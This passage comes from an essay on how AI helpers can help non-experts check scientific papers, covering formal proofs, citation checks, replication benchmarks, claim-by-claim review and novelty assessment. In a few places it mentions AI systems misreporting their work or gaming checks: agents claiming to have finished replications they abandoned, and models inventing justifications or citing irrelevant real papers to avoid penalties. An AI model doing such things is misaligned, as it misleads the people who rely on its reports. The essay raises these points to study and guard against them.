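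Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the corresponding Lean code needs five. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. They conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other because the formal proof doesn't verify it, though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

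This matters less to someone who only needs the final theorem than to someone who wants to use the lemma in other work, for whom it matters a lot because nobody has formally checked the stronger version.

Decomposition suggests a remedy: a helper could put each written lemma beside its formal version, and the judge could check whether the two mean the same thing. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (determining whether a given program will ever stop), which no program can solve in every case. But their result covers all possible texts, and particular comparisons can be much easier. When they pointed GPT-6 Astra to the lemma, it found the difference between four and five derivatives in under four minutes.

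Formalising a proof can also reveal mistakes that reviewers missed. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found a problem in a published argument and worked around it.

### What the Navier–Stokes proofs leave open

One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that they predict an infinite speed somewhere in the fluid. Real fluids can't reach infinite speed, so a blow-up would show a limit of the equations. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September that 10,000 AI agents had found a blow-up, and the proof assistant Lean had checked their proof.

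However, the checked statement allows an outside force to act on the fluid. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the official wording of the prize problem permits such a force, but most experts were interested in what happens without one. The force in OpenAI's proof is also contrived and would not occur in nature. Within two weeks, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method could never work without a force. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, said the main problem was still open even though the prize problem was settled.

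Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster solved the main problem in November, with a lot of help from AI. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) lists their proof of a blow-up with no outside force, which also has a Lean version. They and Matei Coiculescu proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

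In September, a non-expert judge could therefore have known that OpenAI's theorem was true without knowing that it left the more important question open. A helper could have shown the judge the term for the force in the formal statement, but only people who knew the field could explain why the term mattered.

Lean also can't measure what mathematicians learn from a proof. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argued that a solution would not radically change practical work such as weather forecasting, because engineers and scientists already know how well the equations work. He had hoped AI tools would help solve the problem in a way that laid the groundwork for further progress, and worried that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil the problem as a source of new ideas.

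By November the results differed widely in how well people understood them. Tao described the Euler proof as readable. The Navier–Stokes paper had a clear general strategy but still needed a professional write-up. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean, so the theorem was certain before anyone had written out a complete explanation of why it was true. Rubinstein soon posted a 265-page draft guide to that proof, written with AI systems, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements and proves none of them outright.

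Credit is a separate question. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster had released a blow-up result for the Euler equations with an outside force, using a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Tao (2026) wrote that day that outside events had led them to release it far earlier than planned. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), they held back a related result because Lean had not finished checking it. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that the timing of the two releases led to a dispute, in which OpenAI denied any ties to other research.

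A formal proof contains no record of where its ideas came from. A search for earlier work can find published sources, but it can't show what a research group had heard about unpublished work. To check that, someone would need messages, dated drafts and the records of the AI systems.

### AI checks of written proofs

Most papers still contain only written proofs, and AI helpers can look for mistakes in these directly. Google tested such a helper, now called the Paper Assistant Tool, on papers for STOC 2026, a leading conference on the theory of computing. Authors could submit a draft before the deadline and receive a summary and lists of possible mistakes and minor corrections. The tool uses a version of Gemini, Google's AI model, that explores several lines of reasoning and combines them.

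Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) report in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* that authors chose to use the tool for more than 80% of submitted papers. More than 100 people answered a survey afterwards.

| Survey result | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Found the feedback helpful | 97% |
| Would use the tool again | 97% |
| Want access throughout their research | 88% |
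| Said it made the paper clearer or easier to read | 81% |
| Saw educational value for students | 75% |

The tool found calculation errors, misapplied inequalities and gaps in proofs. One author said the tool had found a simple bug that the paper's authors had missed for months and that made their proof "entirely incorrect".

These figures measure only the satisfaction of authors who chose to answer, not how many errors the tool missed or how many of its warnings were false. The tool sometimes reported problems that didn't exist, especially when it misread complex notation or figures. The authors could easily dismiss these warnings because they knew their own proofs. The rate of false warnings would matter much more to a non-expert judge, who couldn't easily dismiss them.

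In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge whether a written proof is correct, using mostly competition problems, and measured their accuracy on 238 proofs that people had labelled. Of these, 141 were correct, so a judge who accepted every proof would have been right 59% of the time. Their best model was right 82.4% of the time, compared with about 75% for two general-purpose models from 2025, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. More recent models may do better.

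An accuracy of 82.4% is still too low for a paper with several proofs. Slowstep has three lemmas and a theorem. If a verifier judged each with this accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would judge all four correctly with probability

0.824⁴ ≈ 0.46

The training method also has weaknesses that matter for non-experts. To label the training proofs, the researchers used three existing models to make five judgements of each proof, and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked samples from each group and discarded the unreliable groups. In the groups they kept, people agreed with 94.3% of the labels. The remaining errors may include flaws that all three models miss, and a verifier trained on these labels could learn to miss them too.

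The other weakness is that the verifier was rewarded for the right verdict, whatever reasons it gave. The researchers added a second model to reject garbled reasoning, but that model didn't check the mathematics. A verifier can therefore learn to reject a bad proof while pointing to the wrong line. Leike and colleagues wanted helpers to explain their answers so that people could check them, but an incorrect explanation would send the judge to a step that has no error.

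Even specialists can have trouble with a proof written by an AI system. In *Even more on AI and math*, a post on the blog AI fails, a researcher describes a problem in theoretical computer science that they first posted in 2015 and could not solve. Ryan O'Donnell, a colleague who works in a different area, gave it to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which produced a proof on the first try after nearly an hour.

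The proof was more than seven pages long. It gave little intuition and introduced so much notation that the researcher couldn't keep it all in mind, despite working in this area. The researcher and O'Donnell both asked the AI to look for faults, partly by testing many examples, and it found none. The researcher eventually decided it would be easier to prove the result again. Knowing which answer to aim for helped, and the new proof took two pages and established something slightly stronger.

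The researcher still believes the original proof is correct, mostly because repeated AI checks found nothing wrong. A non-expert judge would have to rely on the same evidence, which is weaker than several independent checks because a model reviewing its own proof may overlook the same gap it missed while writing. A formal version would remove this doubt, but it wouldn't have given the researcher the understanding that came from writing a shorter proof. The researcher also expects AI to generate a great many proofs, and doubts that there are enough people to understand them all or find simpler versions.

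### Formatting and reporting checklists

An ordinary program can check most formatting rules. Reporting checklists are harder because a program has to find the relevant passage and decide whether it answers the question. For example, the number of times an experiment was repeated might appear in the main text, an appendix or a figure caption.

In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) tested a language model as a checklist assistant at NeurIPS 2024. Researchers volunteered to use it on 234 papers before submitting them. The assistant read each paper and its authors' answers to the NeurIPS checklist, and commented on whether the paper supported those answers. In surveys, over 70% of authors found it useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. The main complaints were inaccuracy (20 of 52 responses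 about problems) and excessive strictness (14 of 52).

The researchers also tried to fool the assistant and found that made-up justifications could improve a paper's scores. This is a serious weakness if an AI system writes the paper, because training could reward the system for inventing justifications. The judge can reduce the risk by requiring the helper to quote the passage in the paper that supports each answer.

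Even an accurate checklist assistant establishes only what the paper contains. Slowstep could pass all these checks and still be wrong:

| Check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The main text fits in nine pages | Anything in those nine pages |
| The paper includes a proof of its theorem | The second lemma is false |
| The authors state how they tuned each method | They tuned the standard method badly |
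| The graphs have error bars | The authors calculated them incorrectly |

Finding out whether the authors calculated the error bars correctly may require running their code again, which is a different kind of check.

### Citations

Language models sometimes invent references with plausible titles and authors. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-generated text, scanned 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference, and reported at least one fabricated reference in 50 of them. It later reported at least 100 fabricated references in about 50 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Those were only about 1% of accepted papers, but reviewers had let them through even though anyone could have tried to look up the references.

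A program can check citations by searching a database for each title and comparing the authors, year and journal with the record. If it finds no match, a person still has to look, since databases are incomplete and authors make typing mistakes, but this takes no specialist knowledge.

A fabricated reference shows that the authors failed to check part of their paper, which is a reason to examine the rest more carefully. It doesn't make the paper's results false, as the NeurIPS organisers pointed out in response to GPTZero's findings. The absence of fabricated references is much weaker evidence of quality, because they are easy to remove.

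A real reference may also fail to support the claim attached to it. Suppose the Slowstep paper says that the standard method "works well without tuning" and cites an earlier study. The reference would pass a database search, because the study exists and its authors, title and year are correct. But the study tested only small networks, and Slowstep's experiments use large ones, so it doesn't justify leaving the standard method untuned.

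To check this, a helper can show the judge the claim beside the relevant passage from the study. Many such comparisons need only careful reading. But a short quotation can mislead people who haven't read the whole text, as Ought's experiment with film reviews showed, and a limitation may appear many pages after the result. The helper therefore also has to look for passages that count against the claim. When the claim and the study use technical terms differently, the judge may need a specialist to say whether both are about the same thing.

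Existence checks could even make this problem harder to see if developers use them in training. A system that loses points for invented references, but not for irrelevant ones, can avoid the penalty by replacing invented references with real papers that don't support its claims.

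## Checking experiments and claims

A judge can often check a citation by reading two passages side by side. Experiments are harder to check because the evidence may be spread across the paper, its code and unreported runs.

### Dividing questions about medical trials

In Ought's later work, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (*Iterated Decomposition*, 2023) asked language models about reports of randomised medical trials. One question was whether the trial used a placebo (a dummy treatment) and, if so, what it was. The answer helps a reader judge the risk of bias, since patients who know they are getting no treatment may behave or report differently.

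To decide whether a trial used a placebo, the original method picked the one paragraph that looked most relevant and had a model answer from it. It was wrong about 14 of 48 trials. All 14 had a placebo, but the method had picked a paragraph that didn't make this clear. The researchers then split the question into which groups the trial compared and whether any looked like a placebo group. They also asked about each paragraph separately and combined the answers. They used similar methods for other questions.

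| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |

Almost all the improvement on the first question came from reading every paragraph, and the questions about groups added very little. Even a simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" was right 94% of the time, though it described the placebo correctly in only 10% of cases. Current models can read a whole paper at once, so they need less help with looking through all of it. Extra steps could also lower accuracy, which fell from 61% to 54% on the last question when the researchers had the model reconsider which of its selected paragraphs it needed.

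Dividing the work let the researchers see which step had failed. But they knew when to look for a failure because they had the correct answers, which a non-expert judge wouldn't have.

### Replicating a paper task by task

Those questions are about what a paper reports, but checking whether its results hold requires running experiments. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code themselves, without seeing the authors' code.

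Each paper has a rubric in the form of a tree. The top requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, branches into the individual contributions, then the experiments behind each, and so on. The researchers kept dividing the requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 final requirements, or leaves, about 416 per paper. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors.

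There are three types of leaf:

- **Code:** does the code appear to implement this part correctly?
- **Execution:** did this part run?
- **Result:** does the output match the paper's finding?

A leaf scores 1 or 0, and every larger requirement gets the weighted average of the requirements directly below it. Suppose a rubric for Slowstep gives its three benchmarks equal weight, and within each benchmark the code counts for 1, execution for 1 and the result for 2. An agent that writes and runs everything correctly but never matches a result scores

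(1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 50%

on each benchmark, and 50% overall. Partial credit is useful for tracking the progress of AI agents. For a verdict on a paper it would be misleading, because this agent has not reproduced any of the findings.

Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a language model. For each leaf, they gave it the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files. To validate it, they compared its grades with human grades on partial replications of five papers. The model they chose agreed with people on 83% of leaves. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. It cost about $66 per attempt, while a larger model had an F1 score of 0.84 and cost $830. Random mistakes partly cancel out in an average over hundreds of leaves, but they would not if a paper had to pass every leaf.

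In April 2025, the best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, the best attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. Much stronger models have since come out, so these scores are weak evidence of how well today's agents would do.

A judge needs more than an agent's own account of its work, because most of the models often stopped early, with output stating that they had finished the whole replication or had met a problem they could not solve. Reading code is also a poor substitute for running it. In a cheaper version of the test that graded only the code leaves, o1's scores correlated at just 0.48 with its scores on the full test.

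A low score is also ambiguous when the aim is to judge the paper. PaperBench assumes the published results are correct and tests the agent. If an agent fails to reproduce Slowstep's results, the paper may be wrong, or the agent may have written bad code.

### Giving each claim a status

Running the authors' own code avoids some of this ambiguity. Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, describe a system that does this as one part of checking a paper claim by claim. It works as follows:

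1. **Extract the claims.** A model lists every explicit claim that someone could check separately. It splits a sentence if its parts need different evidence, and the system confirms that the source text really appears in the paper.
2. **Gather evidence.** Four agents compare the claims with earlier literature, redo derivations, compare the code with the paper's description, and check the design of the experiments, including whether comparisons are fair.
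3. **Run the code.** If only a run can settle a claim, an agent writes a plan, and the user approves the plan and its cost. Another agent runs the authors' code. It may repair file paths or missing software up to three times, but may not change the experiment.
4. **Assign a status.** A model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient and which side it favours. An ordinary program then applies fixed rules to these judgements.

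A claim is Supported if there is enough evidence for it, and Unverified if there is too little evidence to decide. If a claim has a problem, it is Flawed when no reasonable explanation could resolve the problem, and Questioned when the authors might be able to resolve it. For example, "Slowstep beats the standard method on translation" would be Questioned if the paper didn't say how the authors tuned the standard method. FactReview doesn't recommend accepting or rejecting the paper.

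A completed run counts as evidence only if it uses the same data, measure and model as the claim. Without this rule, a helper could present a correct number from the wrong experiment as confirmation.

Yue and colleagues tested FactReview on 300 papers in which annotators had given the claims statuses such as Supported, Flawed or Questioned. The false support rate is the share of Flawed or Questioned claims that a system labels Supported. Each of these errors is a false accept for a single claim. Coverage is the share of Supported claims that the system also labels Supported. Issue recall is the share of Flawed or Questioned claims that the system labels either Flawed or Questioned.

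| System | False support | Coverage | Issue recall | Exact status correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request to a model | 29.6% | 76.8% | 43.7% | 56.9% |
| Claude Code | 16.8% | 80.4% | 68.9% | 71.5% |
| Codex | 15.3% | 81.7% | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| FactReview | 6.8% | 77.6% | 76.4% | 79.2% |

Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Codex is the fairest comparison because it had the same model, instructions and budget as FactReview. FactReview wrongly supported 261 fewer problematic claims than Codex (207 compared with 468), but it also confirmed 165 fewer sound claims (3,130 compared with 3,295).

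Users can adjust this trade-off. By default, FactReview labels a claim Supported only if at least two-thirds of the checks that apply to it find sufficient support. A lenient setting requires only one check to find sufficient support, which raises coverage to 84.7% and false support to 10.4%, both still better than Codex's figures. A strict setting requires every check to do so, which lowers both coverage and false support.

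The researchers also tested letting a language model assign the statuses instead of a program with fixed rules. When the model had the same evidence and the complete rules, false support rose from 6.8% to 12.4%, and coverage rose to 80.9%. This suggests that a judge who wants to avoid false accepts should let a program combine the answers where the rule is clear. Removing the check on experimental design raised false support by a similar amount, to 12.7%.

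The test may favour FactReview slightly, because annotators started from claims that its software had extracted. But Codex extracted claims about equally well, so FactReview's advantage must come mainly from the later steps. The remaining 16.8% of problematic claims count as Unverified. Some of these carry a useful warning that nobody has checked them, but FactReview never extracted others, so a judge would get no warning about those.

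### What rerunning an experiment cannot show

Running code contributed less to these results than the system's design suggests. Only 28 of the 300 papers had code available. Agents completed at least one experiment for 14 of those papers and got usable evidence for eight. The most common obstacle was missing material, such as data or trained models. Leaving out the runs raised the rate of false support on the 28 papers only from 6.5% to 8.0%.

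Even a successful run may not support the claim. One paper presented a system that generates 3D city scenes and said that users could control it with text. FactReview ran the program twice on the same scene, first with the instruction "university campus" and then with "industrial district". Both runs completed and produced textures, but the program passed the same description to the part that draws the scene each time, so changing the instruction made no difference there. A judge who only knew that the code ran would have counted this as a success. The test was informative because it changed the text instruction, which the claim was about, and someone who knows nothing about 3D graphics can follow it.

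*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, likewise warns that code written by AI can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. Checking the code against the method described in the accompanying paper can catch this, but an experiment whose code matches the paper perfectly can still compare methods unfairly.

Suppose the Slowstep team tried 50 settings for their own method and one for the standard method. Their released code contains only the final settings, so anyone who runs it will get the published numbers. The same is true if they repeated the experiment ten times from different random starting points and released only the best run. To detect either problem, a helper needs the records of all the runs, or must run a new experiment that gives both methods equal tuning and several starting points. The new experiment may require far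 more computing than rerunning the code.

A conclusion can also be too broad even when its numbers are correct. In *Scientist Crew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) built a system that writes papers and recalculates every number from the raw results. Two people audited five finished papers, two by this system and three by a single AI agent. The numbers were almost always right, but some claims covered a wider class of methods than the study had tested. For instance, testing only logistic regression does not support a conclusion about all "linear classifiers".

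The system's auditor had approved overbroad sentences because each was linked to a result that the data did support. Nguyen and Bagci therefore made the system list what each study had not tested and check the text against that list. The auditor then caught four of the five overbroad sentences, up from three. The difference is too small to prove much, but a non-expert could use such a list to look for overbroad sentences in a paper's abstract.

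### Finding errors in papers

FactReview's annotators had to decide for themselves which claims were problematic, but other tests use errors that are already known. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors from 83 published papers. Each error had led to a correction or retraction, or the paper's authors had acknowledged it. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were on the list. For every listed error it found, a judge would have had to look through about 15 other reports. Some of those might have been real errors that nobody had noticed, although the researchers thought this unlikely.

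SPOT reveals little about experimental protocol, however, because it contains only two errors in experimental setup, compared with 37 errors in equations or proofs and 27 duplicated images. It excludes errors that can be detected only with outside data or code, which a judge often needs to find a badly run experiment.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, a 2026 evaluation of that tool, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, found more than half of 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. This result isn't directly comparable with o3's 21.1%, which covers all types of error. On equation and proof errors alone, o3 found 62.6% when given four attempts.

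The most detailed recent results come from Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 flaws in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The flaws were in citations, numbers, mathematics and general consistency, and ranged from subtle to blatant. For each paper, AI reviewers received a clean copy and three altered copies with four flaws each (three each for one paper). The researchers gave three models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or detailed instructions that treated each type of flaw as a separate job.

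| Share of planted flaws found | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |

This is some of the best evidence that dividing a review helps AI reviewers, especially weaker ones. It isn't a pure test of decomposition, because the detailed instructions also explained how to do each job, which changed how the models worked. Claude Code could run programs in both conditions, but it wrote none when given the short request. With the detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts for the astrophysics papers, and the share of flaws it found in those papers rose from 28.8% to 61.0%.

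Skepthical, a reviewer that the researchers built, gives each type of flaw to a separate set of agents and requires them to use the relevant tools. It found 70.6% of the flaws in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. Its clearest advantage was on citation flaws in astrophysics, of which it found 46.7%, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but never did.

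False alarms were less common than would be expected from SPOT's precision figure. On the clean copies, AI judges and calculations found that 2.8% of Skepthical's reports were clearly false in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. For most other systems, the rate was below 10%. These rates exclude reports that were uncertain or open to interpretation, which another model had already removed. Reports of mathematical errors were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the leading systems.

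A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. A changed number in a table may contradict the text, but an unfair comparison can be consistent with everything else in the paper. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on 100 planted flaws, points out that nobody knows how well such results carry over to natural errors, or how common each type of natural error is. Zubeldia and colleagues also did not test for missing controls or inadequate experiments, because such faults often have no clear correct answer.

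*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) includes planted flaws in experiments, claims and reasoning. One of the systems it tested found only 26.3% of the experimental flaws and 19.6% of the flawed claims. Another, OpenAIReview, keeps a running summary as it reads a paper. It found 10 to 18 percentage points more of these flaws than a model asked directly for a review, but was hardly better at finding altered mathematical symbols (47.3% compared with 45.8%). A reader can often spot an altered symbol within a single passage, but may have to compare distant parts of the paper to notice a flawed claim.

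### Checking the criticisms

Decomposition can also help a judge who receives a list of possible errors decide which are real. Suppose a helper objects that Slowstep's gain could be due to chance because the authors ran each method only once. The objection has two premises: that they ran each method once, and that results vary enough between runs to explain the gain. The judge can check the first by reading the paper, and can ask the helper for evidence of the second.

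*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on reviews of machine-learning papers. A model rewrote each criticism as a list of premises, including unstated ones, and a logic program checked that the conclusion followed from them. Graduate students in AI then rated whether the criticisms and their 1,748 premises were true, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of language models. The table shows the agreement as weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement.

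| Model | Whole criticisms | Single premises | Premises combined again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Agreement at least doubled for every model when the question was about a single premise, and most of the gain remained after the researchers combined the premises with a weighted average. This is direct evidence that smaller questions bring models' and people's ratings closer together. But the students rated whole criticisms and premises separately, and they often disagreed about criticisms that mixed true and false premises. Some of the gain may therefore come from clearer human ratings rather than better judgement by the models. Even the best kappa, 0.40, is far from close agreement.

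A later test, *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that splitting an evaluation into smaller questions mostly helps weaker checkers. It used 9,267 comments from reviews of 217 papers, and some of the comments misstated what the paper contained. For example, one reviewer complained that the authors had tested their method only on a non-public model, but an appendix reported results with a public one.

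Song and colleagues had GPT-5.5 split each comment into premises without showing it the paper. Jev, a much cheaper model, then gave the probability that each premise was true of the paper. The comment's score was the lowest of these probabilities. The next table shows how often each method rated a random faulty comment as less credible than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Field of the reviewed papers | Jev, whole comments | Jev, premises | GPT-5.5, whole comments |
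|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 49.9% | 63.0% | 63.2% |
| Machine learning | 61.2% | 68.7% | 66.9% |
| Natural sciences | 58.7% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

Splitting the comments brought Jev up to GPT-5.5's level, but not clearly above it. On the language-processing reviews, GPT-5.5 was no better than Jev at checking the same premises. A strong model may already identify a comment's premises when it reads the whole comment. A non-expert could gain more from splitting, as Jev did, but neither study tested non-experts.

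Splitting criticisms into premises also introduced errors. Of the false alarms the researchers examined in the language-processing reviews, 58% arose because the rewritten premises added to, redirected or blurred what the reviewer had said. A judge should therefore see the original criticism beside its premises.

PremiseCheck's advantage disappears when a comment is factually correct but treats a minor problem as serious. On ratings that also counted unimportant concerns and unreasonable requests as errors, it did worse than GPT-5.5 reading whole comments. For example, confirming that Slowstep ran each method only once would not show the judge whether that fault is serious enough to reject the paper.

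## Judging novelty and importance

Whether a fault is serious enough to reject a paper and whether a new result matters are both partly matters of opinion. Helpers can do more to settle whether a result is new, because that is partly a question of fact.

### Dividing novelty into steps

A helper can divide the question of whether Slowstep is new into four steps.

| Step | For Slowstep | What a non-expert judge can check |
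|---|---|---|
| Extract the claimed contributions | The rule for shrinking updates, the theorem, the benchmark results | Whether each claim appears in the paper |
| Find related work | Earlier papers on adjusting the size of updates | Whether each paper exists and came first, but not whether one is missing |
| Compare each claim with that work | Does an earlier rule give the same updates? | Often the whole comparison, if the helper sets it out well |
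| Judge the size of the difference | Is a slightly different rule worth publishing? | Very little |

A search for related work can prove that a method is old by finding one earlier paper that uses it, which the judge can look at. It can't prove that the method is new, because it may miss a paper that uses a different name for it. The judge can reduce this risk by borrowing from debate and rewarding a second helper for every relevant paper that the first one missed.

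The comparison can be easier than it looks. Suppose Slowstep multiplies each update by

|P − N| / (P + N)

where P is the total size of recent updates in one direction and N the total in the opposite direction. If the recent updates were 3, 3 and −2, then P is 6, N is 2 and the factor is 4/8, or 0.5. Now suppose a helper finds an older paper that uses

1 − 2 × (the smaller of P and N) / (P + N)

This formula also gives 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, though it looks different. The judge can try other numbers in a spreadsheet, and a single mismatch would show that the rules differ. No mismatch will appear here, because subtracting the smaller of two numbers twice from their sum always leaves their difference. Slowstep's rule would therefore be old, and the judge could confirm this with school arithmetic.

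If the older formula gave slightly different updates, the judge would have to decide whether the difference mattered, and the spreadsheet would not help with that decision.

### An AI system that assesses novelty

Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, built a system that follows similar steps. They first studied how reviewers judged novelty in 182 ICLR 2025 submissions whose reviews discussed it at length. Reviewers often checked a submission's account of earlier work. They also looked for missing comparisons and distinguished new ideas from better implementations of old ones. Some considered each contribution separately, while others gave one opinion of the whole paper.

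The system works as follows:

1. A program extracts the paper's title, abstract and references, and the sentences that cite earlier work.
2. A model writes five search queries to find related papers that the authors didn't cite. The system adds these to the cited papers, removes any published after the submission, and keeps the 20 most relevant.
3. The model lists the methods, problems, data, results, evaluation and claims of novelty in each paper, and uses these lists to map the field.
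4. It compares each claimed contribution with the most similar earlier work, and checks whether the authors described that work fairly.
5. It writes a one-paragraph assessment that cites its evidence.

Afzal and colleagues then compared the human reviewers' assessments with the system's and with those of two AI systems that write full reviews. They also compared pairs of human reviewers with each other.

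| Compared with a human reviewer | Similar reasoning | Same conclusion | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The novelty system | 86.5% | 75.3% | 16.3% | 3.0% |
| Another human reviewer | 65.1% | 62.8% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| DeepReviewer | 50.6% | 51.5% | 21.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenReviewer | 42.4% | 46.8% | 6.3% | 15.3% |

The system agreed with the reviewers more often than they agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that it judged novelty better than they did. A system that examines every contribution is likely to touch on whatever a particular reviewer mentioned, which raises its score for similar reasoning. The same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also wrote the system's assessments, turned the reviewers' scattered comments into the reference assessments, and judged how well the two matched.

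When the system's judgement differed from a reviewer's, it was usually more favourable to the paper. For a non-expert this is the worse kind of error, because it leads them to accept old ideas as new. This may be because the system reads only the introductions of the earlier papers it retrieves. If an older paper gave Slowstep's rule in an appendix, the system could have that paper in its list of 20 and still classify the rule as new.

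### Whether models prefer the same research as experts

A judge cannot look up how important a piece of research is, so tests of AI helpers on this question often measure agreement with experts. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals on a scale of 1 to 5. An AI model had written three proposals in response to each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each set of three, discussed their scores in pairs and then revised them.

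Baig and colleagues used the revised scores to select 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other and had reported strong confidence in both scores. They estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The estimate is 83% for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the safety researchers 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so this is only just better than guessing. No other model's score was clearly different from chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so skill at those tasks did not carry over to predicting the researchers' preferences.

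Part of the problem was that the models sometimes judged something easier, which was how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Both the researchers and the models had been instructed not to focus on this, but when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models' explanations relied on it 42% of the time. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. On the other 74 pairs, where the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time.

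A non-expert might not notice such a substitution, because it is easier to see whether a proposal answers a question than whether the research would matter. An explanation that a proposal answers the question can sound like a good reason to think the research matters. The models' stated probabilities also shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals appeared in the opposite order.

The experts' preferences are an imperfect guide to which research matters, and the experts formed them quickly. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the schedule of 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for 15 proposals. The commenter also objected that Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web, so neither the researchers nor the model gave a considered opinion.

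AI does better when experiments can show who was right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts research problems in AI development. The models chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The best human attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing for their experiments as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same results (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

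But Sherburn set the problems in advance, so *TasteVal* measures whether a model can find a good route to a given goal. *TASTE* is about which goals and plans are worth pursuing. A model with the skill that *TasteVal* measures could design a better comparison between Slowstep and the standard method, but it might still judge poorly whether the field needs another way of shrinking updates.

### Predicting which papers other researchers will cite

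The research community's citations are a larger source of opinions. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Scientific Judge on about 720,000 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair were from the same field and period, but one had received significantly more citations. The model was given only the titles, abstracts and dates, and had to pick the more cited paper.

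On 1,000 new pairs, the best version was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the same model before training. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave it with the papers in both orders. The training also helped on other measures of what researchers value:

| Which paper in the pair has | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| More citations, for papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
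| Higher scores from ICLR reviewers | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| More attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

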